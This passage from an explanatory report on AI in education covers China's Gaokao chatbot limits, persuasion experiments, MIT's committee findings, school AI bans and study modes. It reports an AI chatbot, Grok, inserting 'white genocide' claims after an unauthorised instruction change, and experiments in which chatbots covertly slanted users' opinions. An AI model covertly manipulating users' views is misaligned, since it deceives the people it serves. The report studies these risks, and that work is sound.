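Lacort also expects AI to reduce the diversity of thought, much as TikTok and Spotify have encouraged shorter songs. Persuasion experiments alone can't confirm this, because opinions can shift without becoming more alike. Suppose three students rate a policy 2, 3 and 4 out of 5. If an AI assistant raises each rating by half a point, the average rises but the ratings stay as far apart as before.

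Attitudes in the autocomplete experiments moved toward the AI's position, which would narrow the range of opinion if people who started further away moved further. AI could also lead many people to make similar choices outside politics. CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026) reports that Chinese experts fear AI tools will lead many students to apply for the same courses. These tools have enough users for this to matter. Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people used Baidu's application assistant on one day in June 2025. However, the experts had not measured a surge in similar applications.

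The Middlebury essays are evidence against uniformity. Contractor and Reyes found that essays written with access to AI were no more alike in wording than the others, although AI had clearly written some of the text. This is a fairly weak test. Students on the same topic had read the same introduction, so even the essays written without AI had a lot in common, and most of the AI group used ChatGPT for explanations or not at all. The comparison also measured the wording of essays on subjects such as carbon capture, not the students' opinions.

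Conversations with ordinary chatbots don't seem to bring political opponents together either. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares ten-minute conversations with six language models to deliberative polls, in which citizens hear balanced information and discuss an issue. The polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the chatbot conversations left it about the same. Opinions did change after the conversations, so a chatbot can influence people without narrowing the gap between the parties.

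AI writing help may also make people seem more alike than they are. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) finds that this help systematically changes how readers see writers and their opinions. A teacher reading thirty AI-assisted essays could easily misjudge what the class thinks.

### Exam-time limits in China

Chinese providers have shown how quickly a few firms can withdraw a service. While 13.4 million students were taking the Gaokao in June 2025, the main chatbots stopped answering questions about photographs of exam papers. *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025) and *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (City News Service, 2026) describe what each chatbot did. On the first morning of the 2026 exam, two journalists at the *Southern Metropolis Daily* tried the chatbots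 again with a screenshot of a mock paper (伍 and 霍, 2026, *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*).

| Chatbot and provider | June 2025 | 7 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Rejected exam papers, accepted ordinary photos | Refused, and told one reporter the function would return after each exam |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Refused questions about photographed test papers | Refused |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Switched off photo recognition in exam hours | Refused |
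| Kimi (Moonshot) | Refused all images in exam hours | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | Similar limits | Refused |

Headlines such as Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) exaggerate the limits on AI tools during China's university entrance exams. The chatbots kept running, and in 2026 everyday conversation was unaffected. But the limits also affected people who weren't sitting the exam, and Mothership reports that some university students lost functions they were using.

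It is less clear who asked for the limits. In late May 2026, a Doubao representative told reporters the company planned to suspend photo-based problem-solving but had received no official notice, according to City News Service. Baidu and the speech technology firm iFlytek also said they had received no instructions. *科技向善，高考期间AI被"上锁"，技术首先要守护公平！* (张, 林 and 张, 2026), a radio commentary, calls the limits an industry consensus, and 新浪网's *面对高考，AI有所为有所不为* (2026) presents them as voluntary restraint.

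IT之家's *鸿蒙智行高考用车提醒发布，途经或停驻考场周边或影响辅助驾驶等* (2026) reports that the education ministry, the internet regulator and the police called for action against high-tech cheating at a meeting in April 2026. Nobody has published an order to the AI firms. The firms may have agreed among themselves, received private instructions, or simply known what the government wanted.

The limits lasted a few days at most and served a purpose that most people would support. They show what firms can do, but they are not evidence of abuse. They also show that students can't always rely on switching, because moving to a rival doesn't help when every major provider withdraws the same function at once. Only someone running their own copy of an open-weight model would have avoided the limits.

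A later case had longer-lasting effects. ByteDance and Alibaba decided to end the customisable AI agents on their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, before new Chinese rules took effect on 15 July 2026, according to *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots*, a newsletter article. Users had turned some of these agents into named tutors. ByteDance said the related Doubao data would be unrecoverable after 15 October, so a student who had spent months setting up a tutor there would lose it. The student could still learn from another chatbot, but would have to start again with it.

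### Prices and data

The prices universities pay for AI have risen at some renewals and fallen at others, so they are not yet evidence that providers exploit dependence. *Big AI vs academia*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, argues that universities should study AI firms' finances before signing contracts, because the pressure to earn a return explains much of the firms' interest in students.

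Providers also learn a lot about regular users. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found that people who used a chatbot over repeated sessions felt closer to it over time and told it more about themselves, though the study can't show that feeling closer caused them to disclose more. A firm whose chatbot has helped someone since they were 13 may have a record of their weak subjects, worries and political views, which it could use for advertising or to tailor an argument to them.

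That information need not stop a student from changing provider, because the student could take it along. Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used AI to get a "handoff document" from their usual chatbot, describing their preferences for the new one. Tailored arguments moved people who trusted the new chatbot before the experiment somewhat further than others (0.060 against 0.021 SD), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

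### What firms have done, and what they meant to do

The best-known case of political slant came in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about subjects such as baseball. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Someone had therefore used the power that worries Hardcastle, though apparently against the firm's wishes. The claims were too blatant to show how hidden persuasion might work, and nobody measured whether they changed any minds.

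Other effects don't require bad intentions. The people who changed their opinions in *DeliberationBench* had talked to ordinary models. The Turkish trial matters more for students, because whether the chatbot lowered their exam marks depended only on its hidden instructions. A provider that makes its chatbot answer at once because users like quick answers could lower many students' marks without wanting to influence anyone.

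Providers may now influence students most by choosing whether a chatbot gives answers by default, since that setting affects everyone who never changes it. This influence is easy to miss because it has nothing to do with politics. Competition limits how far a single provider can improve its default, because a chatbot that refuses to give answers may lose students to one that gives them.

### What governments could do through the same firms

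A government can reach many more people by instructing a few providers than by supervising every school. Since August 2023, China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's app does not discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. The students in the Chinese county study mostly used domestic chatbots subject to these rules. Government rules also led to the end of Doubao's and Qwen's customisable agents, which changed what students could use.

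Competition loses much of its power to protect users when rules require every AI firm to slant its answers the same way, because users can't switch to a rival without the slant and no firm loses customers to another over it. The small effect of hidden persuasion in the American experiment is therefore less reassuring where a government controls schoolbooks, news and chatbots together.

Democratic governments have less control over providers, but they are also large customers. A national contract for schools, such as Estonia's, gives a ministry some say over how a chatbot answers millions of questions. The ministry could use this to require hints instead of answers, or to favour its own account of a disputed historical event. Teachers and parents would be more likely to notice such bias if they could compare the official chatbot with others.

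### Objections and replies

Competition can limit a biased provider's influence when users can easily switch to a rival. Individual students largely can, because many already use several chatbots. Competition works less well when users don't notice the bias, when all providers share it, or when a university has built its courses on one product.

Another objection is that publishers and broadcasters were concentrated too. For decades, three television networks supplied most of the national news that Americans watched, and a few publishers still sell most school textbooks. On this view, a few AI firms do dominate and control their products, but it doesn't follow that they control what people believe. The persuasion results give this some support. Velez and colleagues note that their hidden persuasion had about the same effect as campaign advertisements have on how voters see a candidate, which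 is a small one.

A chatbot is harder to scrutinize than a textbook, which every student in a class can read and critics can buy. It answers in private, can answer each person differently, and can change overnight. But any slant has to appear in its answers, so outsiders can look for it by regularly asking the same questions and comparing the replies, as Velez and colleagues recommend. Such audits would catch a general slant much more easily than one that appears only for certain users.

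Others argue that even if firms have this power, they have little reason to use it, because they would lose users if caught. In the eight-week experiment, people with the slanted chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were small (0.11 to 0.13 SD), and these people sent about as many messages as everyone else. But Velez and colleagues were paying them to use the chatbot, so their behaviour is a poor guide to whether they would have left.

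People are also harder to persuade when they suspect a model of bias. DiGiuseppe (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 people talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Telling them beforehand that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. DiGiuseppe also mentions a small "QuitGPT" movement on the American left, prompted partly by political donations from AI companies and their executives. Total visits to ChatGPT stayed roughly level over the following months, so any boycott was too small to noticeably reduce them.

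A chatbot's hidden slant could still matter in a very close election. If a third of voters used a slanted chatbot and 1% of them switched sides, the margin would change by about two thirds of a percentage point. The 1-point shift behind this calculation is uncertain, and it comes from an issue that Velez and colleagues chose because opinions on it should be easy to change. Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to change.

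### Where the learning studies fit

The learning studies mostly test the premise that people do not gain the ability to do or check the work without AI. They support it mainly for students who have AI do the work for them, since students who used AI in other ways often lost nothing or gained. The studies also provide much better evidence about whether people can do the work than about whether they can check it. The clearest evidence on checking comes from an hour-long experiment with programmers.

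These studies don't test whether learning less makes students easier to influence. The persuasion experiments tested adults, and none compared people who had outsourced their schoolwork with people who hadn't. A student who can't solve the acid problem alone may still recognise a slanted answer about the death penalty.

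## What are schools, governments and AI firms doing about it?

Most responses so far address learning loss. Universities are changing how they test students, some school systems are keeping younger pupils away from chatbots, and AI firms have added modes that hold back answers. Measures to reduce dependence on AI firms are weaker, and several are only advice.

### What MIT found

A committee of professors, students and staff spent the spring of 2026 studying AI use at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its report, MIT (2026), concludes that AI can produce credible answers to almost any written undergraduate assignment, including essays, proofs, science problems and code. The committee describes no formal test of this, but it is easy to believe because AI now proves new theorems. The finding doesn't cover laboratory work or performances, a limit that The Next Web's headline, *MIT report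 says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets*, omits.

The committee's most quoted phrase is "cognitive surrender", which it uses for students falling back on AI at the first hint of struggle. The term comes from Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, who used it slightly differently, to mean accepting a chatbot's answer with little scrutiny. In their experiments, people often did this even when the answer was wrong. The two meanings call for different remedies, because a student can give up early and still check the answer carefully, or try hard and then trust a bad correction. The New York Times' *An MIT report warns AI is causing 'cognitive surrender'* (2026) overstates the committee's claim, which was only that getting answers from a chatbot "can" trigger surrender. The committee cited a preprint for the term.

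The committee also reports that fewer students come to office hours and join online discussions than three years ago. It heard anecdotally that fewer meet in study groups. It gives no attendance figures and did not compare students' unaided abilities with those of earlier students, so its report is better evidence about campus life than about learning loss.

In autumn 2025, MIT's student newspaper, *The Tech*, surveyed 659 undergraduates. Of these, 46% used language models every day, more than 80% used them to explain course material, and more than half used them to complete coursework. About 90% worried at least somewhat about relying on them too much. Respondents to the committee's own survey broadly thought AI made them more productive and also more dependent on it, but only 12% of the people asked replied.

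The university's Quality of Life Survey is more reliable, with about 8,200 respondents. Across the campus, 40% felt that AI made them more capable and 27% felt that it made them more replaceable. Among undergraduates, 34% felt more capable and 40% more replaceable.

Some of these results seem to conflict with the committee's claim that students find the rules on AI confusing. Three quarters of the undergraduates in the newspaper's survey thought instructors' expectations were clear, and 72% in the Quality of Life Survey said MIT had given them adequate guidance. The rules may be clear within each course but differ between courses, which would fit what students told the committee.

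### Exams and what they cost

Many MIT instructors have responded by giving more weight to work that students do under supervision. The committee warns against relying on this. If exams decide the grade, students have less reason to put hours into difficult problem sets, and a short exam can't test whether someone can think about a problem for a week. The committee prefers oral exams, portfolios built over a semester, and homework that students have to discuss in class.

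Oral exams take a lot of staff time. In a course of 300 students, 15-minute oral exams would take one examiner 75 hours, and adding a second examiner to guard against bias would bring the total to 150. Marking 300 written papers at ten minutes each would take 50 hours. Students examined on Friday can also learn the questions from those examined on Monday. The committee accepts that its advice would require more teaching assistants and rooms, and asks whether MIT should limit class sizes.

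Software could conduct some exams. In late 2025 Panos Ipeirotis of New York University had an AI voice agent examine 36 students for about $15 in total. But a university that did this in every course would depend on an AI provider for its exams as well as its tutoring.

There is good evidence that supervised tests help measure learning. On the ALEKS placement test, students' odds of solving a word problem rose when nobody was watching and fell in the testing centre, so an unsupervised test would have hidden any loss. The evidence that exams deter students from outsourcing their work to AI is much weaker. Students in the Chinese county were preparing for some of the most consequential closed-book exams in the world, and AI users' homework time still fell by about 30%. Schools that want students to practise probably have to give them supervised time for it, as well as an exam at the end.

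Some of the committee's cheaper suggestions would do that. Higher Ed Dive highlights its advice that students write early drafts by hand in class and meet regular deadlines, with feedback at each stage. Instructors can also ask for a document's version history, which would show if an essay appeared in three minutes. Strömberg and colleagues likewise inferred outsourcing from the time students spent on homework. Students could fake a longer writing time by having an AI agent type slowly.

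The committee advises against relying on software that is supposed to detect AI writing. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and its errors are independent, a student who hands in 40 essays during a degree has about a one in three chance of being falsely accused at least once. The risk may be higher for students writing in a second language, because detectors can mistake their prose for AI writing. MIT's disciplinary committee does not accept a detector's result alone as sufficient evidence.

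The committee is also wary of "lockdown" browsers, which take over a student's computer during an online test. It says the current ones are buggy and feel like surveillance. According to The Next Web, the EU's AI Act classifies software that monitors students during tests as high-risk, and has banned emotion recognition in education since February 2025.

Universities disagree about whether to limit the number of As. The MIT committee opposes limits because students competing for scarce As would have more reason to cut corners with AI. Harvard will start capping As in autumn 2027, mainly because of grade inflation. There is little evidence yet for either position, though Harvard's cap may provide some.

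Another approach is to let students use AI but give them harder work. The committee says that students in a software engineering course can now build something close to a commercial product in one term, and it asks whether most students still need to write complex programs by hand. This is the same argument people made for calculators, and it is reasonable if students can judge what the AI has written. But that is the skill in which Shen and Tamkin's programmers with an AI assistant fell furthest behind.

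### Bans and age limits

Norway, New York City and Los Angeles all restricted pupils' use of AI in 2026, with quite different rules.

| Place | Younger pupils | Older pupils | Form of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Grades 1–7: generally no AI tools | Grades 8–10: gradual use with trained teachers; upper secondary: pupils learn to use AI | National recommendations |
| New York City | Up to grade 8: no generative AI | Grades 9–12: AI lessons and five small pilots | One-year policy, 2026–27 |
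| Los Angeles | No generative AI | No generative AI | Restriction for 2026–27, under review |

Reuters' *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026) reported on 19 June that Norway would restrict young pupils' use of AI. "Ban" is a strong word, because the government told its Directorate for Education and Training (Utdanningsdirektoratet) to publish recommendations before schools reopened in the autumn, according to a secondary source, Universal-Sci's *Norway to restrict primary school pupils' use of AI*. Pupils who need AI tools as part of adapted teaching are exempt. The directorate's previous advice, in *Kunstig intelligens i skolen*, asked schools to suit teaching to pupils' age and maturity. Its rule on screens has more force because it is part of the curriculum. Since 1 August 2026, schools must be especially careful with digital devices in grades 1 to 4, according to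 a notice from the directorate.

Norway's government points to falling test scores and says one in four pupils reads below the OECD's minimum level. But Norway's scores already dropped sharply in the 2022 PISA round, which pupils sat before ChatGPT was released. AI can't have caused that fall, though it could make a recovery harder.

On 2 September, the NYC Mayor's Office announced New York's moratorium in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). It covers nearly 600,000 children, about two thirds of the city's public school students. The policy, set out in New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, exempts assistive technology for students with disabilities. Every high school student takes two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and where it fails, and up to 50,000 may join one of five pilots. Teachers can still use AI to plan lessons, but not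 to grade.

Los Angeles introduced a new restriction within hours of New York. It had previously let students aged 13 and over use approved AI tools after a lesson on digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive. The change surprised Kelly Gonez, who chairs the school board's AI committee, but she told LAist that she substantially agreed with it. The committee is due to recommend a longer-term policy, and The LA Local lists its meetings up to April 2027. In Chicago, candidates for the school board are signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

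### Will the bans protect learning?

These rules cover what schools provide, but much of the outsourcing happens on homework. According to Axios, the Los Angeles moratorium covers school devices, so a student there can still paste the acid problem into ChatGPT on a phone. Many American teenagers already switch to a personal device when their school blocks a tool.

New York's moratorium also mostly affects children who outsource little. In the ALEKS records, time spent on word problems fell much less in middle school than in high school, and not detectably in grade 5. The better argument for including grades 7 and 8 comes from China, where AI users in grades 7 to 9 lost more than older ones. But that loss came from homework, so the moratorium would prevent a similar loss only if it also changed what students do at home. It might, if parents and teachers take it as a sign that AI is not for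 children.

The bans could also deprive some students of useful lessons. The clearest gains in schools came from supervised lessons like those in Sierra Leone, and a class of 13-year-olds in New York now can't have such lessons. The loss is probably small for elementary school pupils, since those left alone with an AI reading tutor barely used it.

The rules will be hard to enforce. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, calls a ban technically very difficult because companies are building generative AI into so many digital tools. New York's rule covers any software that puts generative AI in front of a young student, which could include a word processor that offers to rewrite a paragraph. The city requires schools to use approved products, but its approval process covers only privacy and security and does not yet check whether a product helps students learn. The mayor's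 office has promised a wider review that would include evidence of learning.

The pilots may not settle much either. Students can use Quill, a reading and writing tool, for up to 15 minutes a week, or about nine hours over a 36-week school year. Students in Sierra Leone averaged about 15 hours with Gemini in eight weeks. Edia, the mathematics tool, can be used only in class. High schools apply to take part, so those that do may be unusually keen. The city plans only a "limited" evaluation. A group of parents, teachers, students and officials will advise on what should follow the moratorium in April 2027, before a full school year has passed.

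### Requiring AI instead

Other institutions have decided that students need more AI, or at least more teaching about it. The Decoder's *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools* reports that Ohio State wants every graduate to be fluent in AI and that the United Arab Emirates is making it a required school subject. By contrast, the same article reports that UC Berkeley's law school banned AI for nearly all graded work from summer 2026 and allows it only for research. One of the four options in MIT's sample course rules is a complete ban, with a warning that it is essentially impossible to enforce outside class.

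There is demand for teaching students to use AI. In the MIT student newspaper's survey, 70% of undergraduates expected AI proficiency to matter in their careers, but only 25% thought the university was preparing them to use it professionally. It is less clear that this teaching protects students' ability to work without AI. In the Tehran statistics course, students who learned rules for using a chatbot asked it better questions, but did not reliably do better without it. A university can require students to learn to use AI and also to show, under supervision, that they can work without it.

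Schools that restrict students' use of AI while staff use it may also lose some goodwill. Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* points out this difference in the new American policies. MIT students saw a double standard when instructors used AI for slides or grading but forbade it in coursework. The committee recommends that instructors disclose their own use.

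### Study modes

Britain's Department for Education has focused on how AI tools behave. Under its safety standards for AI products in schools, revised in January 2026, products for pupils should ask for the pupil's own attempt and give help in steps, rather than give full solutions by default. GPT Tutor has a similar design, and in the Turkish trial it largely avoided the harm that GPT Base did. The standards are guidance for schools and their suppliers, and they do not cover the ordinary chatbots pupils use on their phones.

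The three main providers added modes of this kind to their general chatbots in 2025. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for universities in April and opened it to other users in August. OpenAI launched study mode in ChatGPT in July, and Google launched Guided Learning in Gemini in August. They work similarly. A student who enters the acid problem should get a question, such as how much acid x litres of a 40% solution contains, and then a hint or a check on the next step.

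OpenAI said at launch that study mode was its ordinary model with special instructions, written with teachers and learning researchers. It warned that this could lead to inconsistent behaviour and mistakes. Unlike GPT Tutor, a general study mode has to work out the solution and students' likely mistakes itself. This matters less now that chatbots rarely get school algebra wrong.

The more important difference is that students can switch the modes off. At launch, ChatGPT users could do this mid-conversation, and OpenAI gave parents and schools no way to lock study mode on. A student who wants only the answer can leave the mode and ask again. Those who stay would probably have asked for explanations anyway, so a study mode may help diligent students and do little for those whose learning suffers most from AI.

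Google's trial in Sierra Leone kept students in Guided Learning mode with a teacher in the room, so the gain it found doesn't show what the mode does at home. The Tennessee trial, in which most students ignored an optional tutor, is more discouraging on that point.

### What the firms gain and lose

Competition discourages AI firms from making a study mode compulsory, because students are valuable customers who may keep using the same chatbot when they start work. OpenAI made the paid version of ChatGPT free for college students in the United States and Canada until the end of May 2025, including during final exams. The MIT committee complains that corporations "aggressively push" their AI products in education, including on its own campus.

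But the firms also sell to schools and universities that worry about learning loss, which gives them a reason to build tools that help students learn. A university is more likely to sign a contract for a chatbot that can act as a tutor, and New York picked its pilot tools partly because they keep the student as "the primary thinker". Bans strengthen this incentive, since a company can lose a whole school district at once. Evidence of harm could also lead to stricter rules.

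An optional study mode lets a provider show schools that it cares about learning while still giving answers to students who want them. A firm that went further alone would lose users. Rules that apply to every provider would remove that disadvantage, which is an argument for standards like the British ones. To make much difference, these standards would have to cover the chatbots students choose for themselves, and providers would then need a way to tell a 15-year-old doing homework from an adult who just wants an answer.

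### Reducing dependence on providers

MIT has the most practical response to the risk of being tied to one firm. Its Parley system gives everyone on campus access to open models and models from several companies through one service. The committee urges MIT not to commit to a single commercial provider, and to host more models on its own machines, where outside firms can't collect the conversations for training. Instructors who build courses on such a platform can at least try another model without waiting for a new contract.

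This independence can cost far more than a deal with one firm. Parley gives each user up to $30 of credit a month, or $360 a year, while CSU pays OpenAI about $24 a year for each person covered. Some MIT users find $30 too little, and several groups still buy subscriptions directly from the providers because they get more use for the same money than at Parley's pay-per-use prices. That price difference gives universities and their staff a reason to go back to a single firm. Running the largest open models locally would avoid the problem, but it takes very large clusters of specialised chips.

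The Council of the European Union's *Draft Council conclusions on teachers in the era of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls it "critical" to reduce dependence on AI developed outside Europe, including in education, and asks for more European tools. EU ministers approved the text on 11 May, according to the Council's *Conclusions du Conseil sur les enseignants à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2026). The conclusions do not bind member states, set no purchasing rule and commit no money.

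The document also lists "technological dependence" on AI tools as a threat to critical thinking. A European chatbot would not solve that problem. Students who used it to outsource essays would learn as little as they do with an American one, and the main change would be which company or government could influence them.

Some general laws make it easier to leave a provider. The EU's data protection law entitles people to a machine-readable copy of personal data they have supplied, which helps students who want to take old conversations elsewhere. The EU's Data Act, which probably covers many campus AI services, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a rival and, from January 2027, forbids them to charge for the move. Under either law, a school that switched would still have to rebuild its course tutors on another model and retrain staff. New York State requires vendors to sign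 agreements on how they handle student data, but agreements to keep data safe don't necessarily make it easier to leave.

Competition law has affected chatbots mainly through cases about other products. In September 2025 the judge in the American government's case against Google's search monopoly barred the company from exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app. That should stop Google from paying a phone maker to shut out ChatGPT. But a university can still make Gemini its default because Gemini comes with its email system, as Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences did.

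Publicly funded models could give schools a supplier without shareholders. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with open weights and training data. Schools that adopted it would face the same obstacles as with other open-weight models, including hosting costs and students' preference for the chatbots already on their phones.
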